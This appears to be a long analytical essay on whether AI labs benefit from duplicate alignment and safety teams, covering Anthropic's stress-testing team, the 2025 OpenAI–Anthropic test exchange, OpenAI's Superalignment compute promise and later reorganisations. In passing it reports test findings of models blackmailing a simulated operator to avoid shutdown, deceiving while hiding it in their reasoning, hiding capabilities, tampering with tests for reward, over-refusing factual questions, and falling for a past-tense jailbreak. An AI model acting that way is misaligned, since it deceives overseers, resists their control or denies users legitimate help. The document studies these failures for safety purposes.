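A second team could look for its own way of making the model honest, which would give the lab another chance to find a solution. The team could also build its own deception test, and the lab could compare the results, which might reveal faults in the first team's solution. Both benefits matter more in alignment than in most engineering because nobody knows which methods will work on systems more capable than people.

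In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, replied that Coxon was correct. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger thought Anthropic was trying its best but added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He wasn't arguing for a second team, but a company without a plan has little reason to be confident in whichever approach its only team prefers.

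### What a second attempt adds

If two teams each have an independent 20% chance of finding a method that will align some future model, the chance that both fail is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 36%. The second team costs as much as the first but adds 16 percentage points rather than 20, because there is a 4% chance that both teams succeed, and the lab needs only one success.

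A third team helps only if the first two have both failed, which happens 64% of the time. It succeeds in a fifth of those cases, so it adds 12.8 percentage points to the chance of success.

| Number of teams | Chance that at least one succeeds | Added by the last team |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 20 points |
| 2 | 36% | 16 points |
| 3 | 48.8% | 12.8 points |
| 4 | 59% | 10.2 points |

If each team independently succeeds with probability p, the nth team adds p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ to the chance that at least one succeeds. Another team is worth funding as long as that added chance, multiplied by the value of success, exceeds the team's cost. Say success is worth ten times the cost of a team. If each team has a 20% chance, the lab should pay for four teams. At 60% it should pay for only two, because at least one of them will probably solve the problem. A lab that doubts all its approaches can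 therefore have more reason to duplicate than a lab with a good one. At 5%, though, even the first team isn't worth its cost. But preventing a catastrophe is presumably worth far more than ten times a research team's budget, so labs are unlikely to reach that point.

Having two teams is less attractive if the lab can't hire more people and must split its existing team. If each half has only a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 19%, slightly below the undivided team's 20%. Splitting improves the odds only if each half has more than about a 10.6% chance. Even a full-sized second team adds less than 16 percentage points if the two teams tend to fail for the same reasons.

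### Starting several approaches and dropping the weaker ones

A lab can run several projects side by side in the early stages, while they are cheap, and decide which to continue after learning more about each. This costs less than funding every project to the end. Richard Nelson, an economist working on a study of the US Air Force's research policies at RAND, a research organisation, built a mathematical model of this strategy in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959).

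Nelson thought the Air Force had the clearest case for parallel development when it wanted a large technical advance, was very unsure which design was best, and could build prototypes for a small part of the total cost. The early work also had to reduce that uncertainty substantially. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* also allows for developing several systems completely in some cases, then choosing the one with the best combination of performance and production cost.

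A made-up example shows why the early trials matter. Suppose an alignment method costs £10 million to develop fully and £1 million to try out first, and has a 20% chance of working. Every method that would work passes the trial, and so do half of those that wouldn't. The chance of passing is then 60% (the 20% that would work plus half of the other 80%), and a method that passes has a one in three chance of working.

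| Plan | Average cost | Chance of success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Develop one method without a trial | £10 million | 20% |
| Try one and develop it if it passes | £7 million | 20% |
| Try two and develop only one that passes | £10.4 million | 28% |
| Try two and develop every one that passes | £14 million | 36% |
| Develop two methods without trials | £20 million | 36% |

With trials, the lab gets the full benefit of two attempts for £14 million instead of £20 million. It could also spend £10.4 million, slightly more than it costs to develop one untested method, and raise its chance of success from 20% to 28%. These savings disappear if the trials are expensive or uninformative. At £8 million a trial, trying two methods and developing every one that passes costs £28 million on average. If every method passes the £1 million trial, the same plan costs £22 million, including £2 million for trials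 from which the lab learns nothing.

Alignment easily meets two of Nelson's conditions, because the advance sought is large and nobody knows which approach is best. Early trials are often cheap too, since researchers can test an idea on a small model or an existing one. DeepMind's work on sparse autoencoders fit this pattern well, and its researchers largely dropped it after disappointing trials.

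It's less clear that a good result in such a trial means much. The Air Force could fly a prototype, but nobody can yet test a method on a model far more capable than its overseers. A method that depends on human judgement might therefore pass every trial and still fail later. Early trials can remove many bad ideas, but they may leave a lab with several promising methods and no way to choose among them.

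Nelson's strategy also requires somebody to stop the weaker projects. That is easier when one team runs all the projects and can move people to the surviving one than when each project has a permanent team with its own manager and office. DeepMind's AGI safety team already pursues many approaches under one leadership. So the argument supports trying several approaches, but it supports a second team only if a single team wouldn't give a rival approach a fair try. For example, researchers who have spent years on debate might be slow to fund its replacement.

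No frontier lab appears to have publicly given Nelson's argument as its reason for having alignment teams at two sites.

### A second team that checks the first

The 36% figure holds only if the lab can recognise a working method. Suppose instead that each team has a 20% chance of producing a method that works, a 30% chance of producing one that only seems to work, and a 50% chance of producing nothing. With one team, the lab adopts a working method 20% of the time and a bad one 30% of the time. With two teams, if the lab picks at random between methods that look good, it adopts a working method 30% of the time and a bad one 45% of the time. The second team therefore increases both chances by half.

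The lab could instead have the second team check the first team's methods. If the second team caught two thirds of the bad methods and never rejected a good one, the lab would still adopt a working method 20% of the time, but would adopt a bad one only 10% of the time. If the lab can wait when it has no method, checking is probably the better use of the money. If it expects to release the model regardless, it may need a second attempt more.

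In January 2024, Hubinger announced that he was leading a new Alignment Stress-Testing team at Anthropic, with two other members. The team would look for ways Anthropic's alignment techniques and evaluations could fail, and demonstrate those failures in experiments. If Anthropic's plans weren't going to work, the team was supposed to prove it to the company and the public. Hubinger thought that a serious search that found nothing would be somewhat reassuring but wouldn't guarantee safety.

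Other people would run Anthropic's routine safety tests, which determine when the company should pause or take further precautions. Hubinger's team would examine whether those tests and precautions were good enough. For example, if a model passed a test for dangerous abilities, the team might investigate whether a model could pass it by hiding what it could do.

In their first large project, the stress-testers trained deceptive models and found that the deception survived safety training. Other researchers can use such models to improve their techniques, but a technique adjusted until it fixes one deceptive model may not fix the next. Hubinger therefore wanted to hold back some of the more natural examples for testing. It helps if a separate team keeps these examples, because researchers who know what is in the test can hardly avoid preparing for it.

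Anthropic later required internal review in its updated Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary commitments on catastrophic risks, according to *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic* (Hubinger, 2024).

Anthropic published an example of the team's reviewing in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk that the company's models would act against people's wishes in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. It focused on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's most capable model when writing began, and judged the risk very low but not completely negligible. Hubinger and Daniel Ziegler wrote the internal review, and METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, wrote an external one. Both sets of reviewers saw evidence that wasn't in the report and worked with its writers through several rounds of revision.

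The reviewers agreed with the overall assessment of risk but doubted some of the arguments and evidence. Bowman and colleagues largely agreed with the reviews, though not with every criticism, and substantially revised their account of how sabotage might happen. The exercise also supported training changes meant to make models' reasoning more honest and easier to monitor. This is good evidence that the writing and review were useful, but weaker evidence for an internal checking team in particular, because Bowman and colleagues credit the drafting and both reviews together.

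The stress-testing team was still working in 2026. When METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage risk report for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave METR a draft of the team's own review. In its risk report for another model, Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that it had given the internal team the passages it removed from the public version. A reviewer without those passages might not be able to tell whether they supported the conclusion or undermined it.

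The team's place in the company is less clear. Anthropic doesn't name the stress-testing team on its public page about alignment research. Hubinger now leads alignment science as a whole. If the stress-testers still report to him, he is responsible both for much of Anthropic's alignment research and for finding fault with it. A checking team's independence shouldn't depend on its manager's frankness, even though Hubinger has been unusually frank about the company's lack of a plan.

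### When OpenAI and Anthropic exchanged tests

OpenAI and Anthropic provided a more direct test of whether a second team notices different things. In June and early July 2025, each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models, and they published the results on 27 August. Each company loosened some of the safeguards around its models so that the tests could run. OpenAI (2025) used its existing tests with few adjustments and found them straightforward to run. Repeating safety tests can evidently take much less work than repeating the research behind a new alignment method.

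Anthropic tested four OpenAI models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The last two are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Anthropic had expected to help with clearly harmful requests, including ones about drugs and terrorist attacks. A direct request was usually enough, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests Reveal Their AI Models Helped Plan...*. In another test, o3 agreed with a simulated cancer patient who believed their oncologist was poisoning them.

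Anthropic also tested whether models would blackmail a simulated operator to avoid being shut down. Every model in the study, including Anthropic's own, tried it at least sometimes. OpenAI's o3 did so in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic still found o3 better aligned overall than its own Claude Opus 4.

OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and found different weaknesses:

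- On factual questions without web access, the Claude models refused to answer as much as 70% of the time. They made fewer false statements than o3 but also gave fewer correct answers.
- Both models were vulnerable to a simple trick in which the user rewrites a harmful request as a question about the past. OpenAI's o3 resisted this better.
- In one test, Opus 4 recognised that a user was trying to extract a password, decided not to reveal it, and then printed it while explaining its decision.
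- When o3 planned to lie, its written reasoning usually made the plan explicit. Opus 4 often avoided words connected with lying even when it went on to deceive, which would make it harder to catch by reading its reasoning.

It's hard to tell how much of this was news to OpenAI. It said it was already working on most of the problems Anthropic raised, and it had also found for itself that its reasoning models were generally safer. It credited Anthropic with testing areas it hadn't prioritised, such as whistleblowing, bizarre behaviour and conversations about spirituality, but took those results mainly as confirmation that its models behaved well in unusual situations. A company has an obvious reason to say it already knew about its faults. Even so, the exchange is better evidence that two teams test different things than that either found a serious problem the other had missed entirely.

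One of OpenAI's tests shows how a team could miss such a problem. The researchers told each model to act as a maths tutor and never give the student the answer, then tried to talk it into giving the answer. OpenAI's o3 and Sonnet 4, with its reasoning turned off, did best, but they failed in different ways. o3 was more likely to give in to appeals to authority or pity, such as a message about a programme director or a blind student. Sonnet resisted those appeals but was more likely to believe a user who claimed that the tutoring rules had changed, a claim o3 usually ignored. A team that had studied only o3's failures might have written a test full of authority figures, which Sonnet would have passed easily. However, one OpenAI team found both weaknesses with one set of prompts, so a lab can get some of this benefit by making its tests more varied.

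Both companies had designed many of their tests around their own models, which makes it hard to rank the models fairly. OpenAI had developed almost all of its 13 scheming scenarios against its smaller reasoning models, and Anthropic had designed the blackmail scenarios with Claude's habits in mind. But OpenAI's scenarios also caught problems in Claude. OpenAI ran each one 100 times and found almost no difference between the two companies' models, although one might expect scenarios built to catch OpenAI's models to favor Claude.

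A second team can also report faults that don't exist, so people have to spend time checking its findings. In one test, OpenAI took 60 forbidden questions, disguised each in about 20 ways and used an automatic grader to score the answers. The Claude models scored slightly worse than o3 and o4-mini. When OpenAI's researchers read the answers, they decided that most of the gap came from the grader's mistakes. For example, a simulated landlord asked how to turn away tenants with babies or disabilities without breaking the law. Sonnet 4 refused outright and passed. Opus 4 told the landlord to apply the same lawful criteria to everyone, and the grader marked this as a fail.

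Anthropic's argument for sharing ideas between organisations is close to the argument for duplication: "No single research team can explore the full space of productive evaluation ideas alone," it said in a passage VentureBeat quoted. But OpenAI's researchers had different models, tools and managers from Anthropic's. Two teams inside one company would normally have more in common, so they would probably find fewer of each other's mistakes.

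OpenAI wanted more standardised software for future exchanges, which would make them even easier to run. But if the companies also standardised the scenarios, they would run much the same tests and gain less from the exchange.

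## The suspicion that a second team is for show

Kyle Wiggers (2024), in *Google DeepMind announces AI Safety and Alignment*, asked why Google needed two groups to work on the same problem. Writing for TechCrunch on the day of the announcement, he warned that any answer was speculation because Google had revealed so little. He guessed that Google wanted the new team near its headquarters while it raced its rivals and was "attempting to project a responsible, measured approach to AI".

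Google had reason to want to look responsible. With the right prompt, Gemini would write deceptive material about the coming presidential election, describe plays from a Super Bowl that hadn't happened yet, and make false claims about the Titan submersible with citations that looked real. Policymakers were complaining. Wiggers presented Google's investment in safety as its response, then added, "At least, that's the official story." He also wondered whether someone leading work on such serious risks should split her time with a university lab. Dragan replied that her research in the two places was complementary.

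Those complaints don't explain the AGI team very well. An invented Super Bowl is a fault in a current model, and Google had assigned such faults to other teams in the new organisation. It could have answered its critics by announcing only those teams. But OpenAI already had a team for superintelligence, and Google may not have wanted to look less serious than its rival.

The technology site CXOToday was blunter than Wiggers, calling Google's efforts tokenism because Google hadn't explained how the organisation would work or what jobs it would add. That is weak evidence, since companies often give few details about reorganisations they are serious about.

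The announcement is weak evidence too, because a company that cared about safety and one that only wanted to appear to care would both make it. If a reader starts out 50% confident that Google is serious, and 90% of serious companies and 80% of the others would announce such a team, the announcement should raise that confidence to only about 53%. Whether a company keeps a promise of scarce resources is stronger evidence, once there has been time to keep it. If 80% of serious companies and 20% of the others would keep the promise, keeping it should raise the reader's confidence from 50% to 80%, and breaking it should lower it to 20%.

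### OpenAI's promise to Superalignment

OpenAI made a promise of that kind in July 2023, when it announced its Superalignment team and committed 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to the work over the next four years. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, who had led the company's earlier alignment team. According to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023), Leike said that most of that earlier team had joined the new one. So Superalignment was largely an existing team with a more powerful leader and a much bigger promise of computing power, and how much of it was new depended on whether OpenAI kept that promise.

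OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of its computing power, but the team never got close to that, according to about half a dozen people familiar with its work. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported for Fortune that the team's share came from a general budget that OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra chips between budgets, but OpenAI's leaders routinely refused Superalignment's requests. OpenAI didn't respond to Fortune's questions.

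One of those people said that OpenAI had never told the team how to calculate the 20%. Suppose the company had enough chips in July 2023 to supply 100 units of computing power a year. The team could then have understood the promise in at least three ways:

| Meaning of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
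| 5% every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Nearly all of it in the last year | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 |

The most generous version of the promise would give the team four times as much computing power as the others. If OpenAI meant to provide nearly all of it in the final year, it owed the team almost nothing by May 2024, when it closed the team. The promise also covered only the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's supply then grew to 400 units a year, even the most generous version would give the team only 5% of that.

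Leike resigned that May, shortly after OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had been "sailing against the wind", sometimes without enough computing power for crucial research. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs in the company.

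Kahn's sources disagreed about when the shortage of computing power began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with other board members to fire Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who soon returned. On this account, the team lost the one member with enough influence to win arguments over computing power. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. If that source is right, the sceptics have a better case, because OpenAI was failing to honour its promise even while Sutskever was there. If the others are right, OpenAI may have meant what it said in July, but the team depended too heavily on one person.

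Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and agreed that OpenAI had to keep improving its safety work as its models raised the stakes. They described an approach based on rigorous testing and a "very tight feedback loop", with more emphasis on models in development than on theories about much later ones. This is a reasonable view of how to do safety research, and Dragan's was similar. But it doesn't address Leike's complaint, because a company that believes in testing current models can still give a team the chips it promised.

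The sources were all anonymous, so their account is harder to check. They feared losing their jobs or shares, and OpenAI had required departing staff to sign agreements that let it take back the shares of anyone who criticised it. Altman said OpenAI had never enforced this term and that he was embarrassed by it. Leike complained about computing power under his own name, which makes their account more credible.

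The team was not purely for show. In December 2023 it published experiments in which a weaker AI model successfully controlled a stronger one, a small version of the problem people would face with superintelligence. One source told Kahn that the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas. OpenAI seems to have created a real team and then given it too few resources. Wiggers suspected a different failure at Google, but an outsider could hardly have told the two apart from the original announcements.

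### Google's record

Google never promised its American team a share of anything. Dragan said only that DeepMind would put more resources into safety, so nobody can show that Google broke a promise, as Kahn's sources showed OpenAI had. The evidence on Google is about its AGI safety work as a whole.

The AGI safety team says it nearly doubled in size over 2023 and the first part of 2024, which is unlikely for a team that exists only on paper. But the growth in 2023 came before the announcement, so the new organisation can't have caused it. That growth is better evidence that Google already took the work seriously than that the American team added much.

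Google also kept its promise of a framework for evaluating risks, but it later weakened the framework. According to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), an assessment of nine AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, Google wrote in the first version that in some circumstances "we would put on hold further deployment or development". In the second version, it wrote that its response "may involve" a pause. The third version and its April 2026 update contain no commitment to pause.

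The Future of Life Institute also counted publications on extreme risks, extending a list that the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman had compiled up to July 2025. The count includes work on interpretability, supervising advanced models and testing for dangerous abilities.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
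| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |

Google DeepMind's 40 publications are good evidence that its safety researchers do real work, but poor evidence that the February 2024 announcement changed anything, because the company published most in the year before it. OpenAI published six times as much in 2024, the year it closed Superalignment, as in 2023. Such counts can mislead because papers can take a year or more to finish, and researchers keep publishing after their team has closed.

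The drop at Google DeepMind may also be due to a change in the kind of work its researchers do. Shah told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in December 2025 that the AGI safety team increasingly needed people who would "do the obvious thing and land it" rather than look for the ideal method and write a paper about it. If he is right, the team may be publishing less partly because it is making more changes to Gemini.

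Shah also answered the suspicion directly. DeepMind has had an AGI safety team since well before he joined, he said, and "they didn't need to have it". By this argument, the company must care because it was spending money it could have kept. The argument is stronger for the early years, when few people outside the field were asking about AGI safety and a team would have earned DeepMind little good publicity. By 2024 the publicity was worth more, and 50 researchers would have been a small expense for Google even at £2 million each a year. Shah also runs the team, so one would expect him to defend it.

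He advised people outside the AI companies to think of them as apathetic, not hostile. Gemini has to satisfy perhaps a hundred requirements at once, including speed, many languages and following instructions, and a change meant to improve safety can damage any of the others. DeepMind can therefore make only a few safety changes at a time. This suggests a third possibility besides a serious commitment and a show, which is that the company means well and pays for a capable team but uses only a fraction of the team's work.

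### What outside reviewers grade

The Future of Life Institute asked seven outside experts to grade companies using 37 indicators for its July 2026 index. The reviewers graded what companies test, publish and commit to, and who has authority to act on a danger. None of the indicators concerns whether a company has two teams working on the same problem. Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, on a scale where a C is worth 2 and a B is worth 3. All three did worse on preparing for extreme risks from future AI, where Anthropic and OpenAI received a D+ and Google DeepMind a D.

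The reviewers came closest to judging the number of teams when they commented on Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese company. They counted it as progress that the company has one team working on the safety of its Qwen models and another on security. Those teams divide the work, and the reviewers didn't consider whether either repeats what the other does. They also slightly raised the grades of Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, another Chinese company, for having dedicated safety teams, although neither had published a safety framework. The effect was small, since both still received a D- for frameworks. But if reviewers give credit for having a team, companies have a reason to announce one whether or not it does much.

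In its survey, the institute did ask the companies to name each technical safety team, describe its work and give the approximate number of full-time technical staff. OpenAI listed eight subteams and projects and Anthropic named several teams, but neither gave numbers. Google DeepMind appears to have left the question blank. Z.ai reported "10+" staff for a team that works on the safety of its current products. The leading companies therefore did not use an easy opportunity to answer the sceptics.

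The reviewers were more critical about authority. They couldn't tell which body inside Google DeepMind could stop a release unless executives agreed. They also wanted OpenAI's leadership to lose its power to overrule the Safety Advisory Group. These criticisms matter for a second team because executives can overrule two teams as easily as one if both can only advise.

The reviewers also found that executives at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI sounded more reassuring than their companies' conduct justified. This made stated commitments an unreliable guide to practice, which supports a more general form of the suspicion. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

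Some of the reviewers are prominent critics of the companies. David Krueger, who teaches at the University of Montreal, called the lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous" in a comment that the Future of Life Institute published with the grades. The institute also acknowledges that it relies mainly on public information and often can't tell a company with poor safety practices from a secretive one. If Google had an excellent second team and said nothing about it, the reviewers couldn't give Google credit for it.

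### How to tell a working team from a symbolic one

The new team's size is hard to interpret unless the company also says where its members came from. If a lab with 20 alignment researchers announces a team of 15, and 12 of them come from the existing 20, the lab has added three people. It is more useful to compare how many people across the company work mainly on alignment before the announcement and a year later. OpenAI would probably have looked less impressive by this measure in July 2023, since most of its earlier alignment team moved into Superalignment.

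Superalignment's experience also suggests how a lab should promise computing power. It could promise its safety teams at least 5% of the computing power it uses for research each quarter, and have someone outside those teams publish the actual figure. Shah dislikes firm commitments because the best methods keep changing. For example, safety researchers once wanted to train models on more writing about alignment, and many now want to remove it from the training data, partly so that a misaligned model won't know how people plan to catch it. His objection applies less to a promise of computing power, because researchers can still change their methods. If a lab has two teams, the figure should cover both, because the lab could otherwise supply the second by taking chips from the first.

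It matters when a team gets access to a model and which version it gets. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers finished their work after its own staff had begun using the model widely. An internal team with the same access would learn of some dangers after its colleagues had been exposed to them. Google DeepMind said it had made "very minor" changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro between its final safety tests and its release. Such changes may be harmless, but Shah told Wiblin that small changes late in training can greatly affect how willing a model is to misbehave. A working team should be able to test the version that customers will use, early enough for the results to matter.

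Changes to released systems are the hardest evidence to fake, particularly when the company gives something up to make them. Shah said that Google tests each model before launch for present-day harms, such as helping someone write a suicide note, and won't release it if the results are bad enough. An example of a launch Google had delayed for this reason would be more convincing than the policy. One release with no visible changes wouldn't prove that a team was symbolic, because DeepMind can make only a few safety changes at a time and some of them are filters outside the model. Over several releases, though, a working team should be able to name something the company did differently because of its research. Outsiders can't apply this check to Google's American team, which doesn't appear as a separate group in DeepMind's later accounts.

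## The case for one safety organisation

DeepMind can make only a few safety changes to Gemini at a time, which is a reason to put one person in charge of choosing them. Suppose a model's builders have time for three safety changes before release, and two alignment teams each ask for three. Neither team has the authority to rank the other's requests, so the builders choose, and they may well pick whatever is easiest to add. A leader in charge of both teams could compare all six and insist on the best three.

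That leader can also settle disputes. If OpenAI's two teams that build monitors for misaligned agents disagree about how many false alarms to allow, a shared manager can decide in an afternoon. Without one, the teams have to escalate the dispute until it reaches someone who oversees both, and that person probably knows less about monitors than either team.

Release decisions may benefit most from having one safety organisation, because its head can tell the builders at the start of a project which tests the model must pass and what happens if it fails. If there are two heads of safety, each can add a requirement in the final week.

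These arguments support having one leader, but that leader can still keep two teams apart. For example, she could have both test the same model without comparing notes until they had finished. A lab can therefore accept the whole case for one safety organisation and still fund independent attempts at the same task within it.

### OpenAI after Superalignment

OpenAI had a single trust and safety division until 2023. Its head, Dave Willner, stepped down that July. The company gave up looking for a successor and replaced the division with Safety Systems, Superalignment and Preparedness, according to *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023). The three-way split lasted less than a year, until OpenAI closed Superalignment in May 2024 and moved the team's researchers into its broader research arm.

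Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, was more sympathetic to that move than most commentators, though he thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority. The structure is attractive because Superalignment had struggled to get computing power as a separate team, and researchers who share a department with the model builders may find it easier to get their work used.

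After OpenAI's next two team closures, staff moved to different parts of the company. In October 2024 Miles Brundage resigned and OpenAI broke up his AGI Readiness team. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, described the team's job as thinking about policies to help both the company and society. Brundage said he wanted more independence and more freedom to publish, and wrote that no frontier lab, including OpenAI, was ready for AGI. His economists joined OpenAI's new chief economist, the rest went to other groups, and some of the team's projects passed to a new team called Mission Alignment.

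Sam Altman announced on 25 September 2024 that Joshua Achiam would lead OpenAI's Mission Alignment team. OpenAI closed the team in February 2026 and moved its seven employees to other teams, as Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* first reported. Achiam became "chief futurist" and resigned that July. A spokesperson attributed the closure to the routine reorganisations of a fast-moving company and said the other members were doing similar work in their new jobs.

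OpenAI's closure of its Mission Alignment team is weak evidence about whether it needs two groups doing technical alignment research. The team had seven people and a much vaguer job than Superalignment's. Platformer reported that OpenAI created it to promote the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone. Other coverage makes it easy to mistake for a second alignment research team. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) quoted OpenAI's own description of the team's purpose as keeping AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values", and The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* called it Superalignment's successor.

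Within weeks of that closure, Altman handed responsibility for safety to Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer. Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*, citing The Information, reported that security went to Greg Brockman. Safety was therefore already under OpenAI's research leadership before the better-known reorganisation of July 2026.

### What Chen's memo blamed

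In July Maxwell Zeff reported for Wired that Johannes Heidecke, head of Safety Systems since 2024, was leaving after a reorganisation meant to integrate safety and research. Chen told staff in a memo that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, who was already head of alignment and became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at OpenAI, became interim head of Safety Systems under Glaese.

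Chen wrote that the demands on safety were still growing because OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and release cycles were much shorter. "As a result," he continued, "we have bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before." In the passages Zeff quoted, Chen didn't say that OpenAI had too many safety teams or that any two of them were doing the same work, so those passages are not an admission that duplication had failed.

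A faster release schedule can cause coordination problems even when every team has a different job. Suppose OpenAI's safety teams need ten working days per model to compare their findings and agree on what to fix. Those ten days take up about 8% of the cycle if the company releases a model every 120 working days, but a third of it if it releases one every 30. The teams may also have to discuss the next model before they've finished with the last.

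A merger that cut the ten days to six would save about 3% of the longer cycle and 13% of the shorter one. The benefit of having one leader grows as releases speed up, which is a reasonable argument for OpenAI reorganising when it did. However, some of the ten days may go on arguments that improve the result. If Glaese saves time by settling a disagreement before anyone has worked out who is right, the decision may be worse.

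OpenAI could also have eased the problem by releasing models less often. In the quoted remarks, Chen treats the pace of releases as something the safety teams must adapt to, although OpenAI sets that pace itself, under pressure from its competitors. OpenAI had launched GPT-5.6 that same week and said it showed concerning forms of misaligned behaviour compared with earlier models.

Gizmodo offered two readings of the reorganisation. The more generous one is that AI companies are young, so where they need safety work may keep changing, and a sensible test today may be an unnecessary bottleneck tomorrow. The other is that OpenAI may have been trimming its safety procedures to release products faster and justifying this afterwards. Gizmodo acknowledged that it had no direct evidence for the second reading. The memo is consistent with both, since a company would complain about coordination whether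 it wanted its safety tests to work better or to delay releases less.

The change gave Glaese authority over both teams that build monitors. She could merge them, give each a different kind of misbehaviour to catch, or leave both alone so that each can check the other, and any of these would be better than unplanned duplication.

### Who can still say no

Critics cited by The Next Web argue that a safety team inside research is less independent than one that reports separately, and has less leverage to delay or block a product. According to aidatumpoint's *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, the safety teams report to Glaese, who reports to Chen. Chen is responsible for OpenAI's research, so a long delay to a model is a problem for him as well as for the product staff. A manager in his position might sincerely believe in safety and still find reasons to put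 off acting on a particular warning.

The extra layer of management also makes warnings less likely to get through. If Heidecke reported directly to Chen, as the earlier change suggests, then his staff had to convince two people that a warning was valid. Now they have to convince Jain, Glaese and Chen. If each manager has an 80% chance of taking a valid warning seriously, the chance that it gets through falls from 64% to about 51%. A second route to the top, with three other managers who judge independently, would raise that to about 76%. It would also carry more false alarms, which are disruptive when release cycles are short.

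OpenAI replies that integration involves safety researchers sooner. Chen told Wired that safety needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. For example, a coding model that earns its reward by passing tests could learn to tamper with the tests instead. If a safety researcher realises this while helping to plan the training, the builders can change the reward in a day. A researcher who first sees the model a week before launch can only propose a filter, another round of training or a delay, and will have to push hard for any of them. A company that catches more problems at the planning stage should need to block fewer releases.

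This is probably right about most problems, but it doesn't answer the critics. The researcher has early influence because the research leaders want her advice, but her power to stop a release matters when they don't want it. Working on the model from the beginning may also make her a worse judge of it, because in the final review she will be assessing a reward she helped design. A lab could address both problems by having the people who improve the training report to research and the people who judge the finished model report elsewhere.

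OpenAI does have one check outside that chain of command. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, leads a four-person panel with the authority to halt the release of a system it finds unsafe, according to an Associated Press interview in Fortune (2025). The panel can block a release even if Glaese and Chen approve it. But four people can't do all the testing of a frontier model, so they presumably rely on what OpenAI's staff tell them. If managers in research don't pass warnings up, the panel may never learn that it had a reason to act. It would help if safety researchers could take their findings directly to Kolter.

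OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes stacking interventions to create "safety through redundancy". The redundancy is in layers of protection, such as training a model to refuse a harmful request and also running a monitor in case it doesn't. One organisation can build all the layers, so OpenAI can consistently want both redundant safeguards and a single head of safety. But one bad decision by that person about priorities can weaken several layers at once.

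A single safety organisation also depends more on its leader staying, and OpenAI has had trouble keeping its safety leaders. Heidecke had replaced Lilian Weng, who left in 2024. Sandhini Agarwal, another former leader of safety teams, left in July 2026, the month Achiam resigned. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* also reported that the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, had left after less than a year, and cited a Wired report that the teams aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were in the middle of a messy reorganisation. With two separate safety groups, one can carry on with its plans when the other loses its head, but if Glaese leaves, all of OpenAI's safety teams will be waiting to hear what her successor wants.

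### The dispute over Preparedness

On 18 August 2026, a day after TNW relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The two accounts agree on more than the headlines suggest.

| Question | Financial Times | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the Preparedness team still exist? | No | Yes |
| Who is responsible for the risks? | Senior staff in existing teams, with separate owners for biology and cybersecurity | Separate research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement |
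| Whom do those people report to? | Not named | Saachi Jain |

Both sides say the work is divided by subject. They disagree about whether the people doing it are still a team, which may depend on what "team" means. If the three leaders sit in different groups and share only a boss, the Financial Times could fairly call Preparedness disbanded, and OpenAI could as fairly say that the same people are doing the same work under the same name.

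It would be more useful to know whether the three leaders share staff and a budget, and whether anyone combines their findings into one assessment. OpenAI mentioned no head of Preparedness in its statement. Dylan Scandinaro had led the team only since February, according to famesystems' *OpenAI Disbands Its Third Safety Team in Two Years* (2026). The Next Web's list of earlier closures would make Preparedness the fourth safety team to close, after Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment, so the count depends on what each source calls a safety team.

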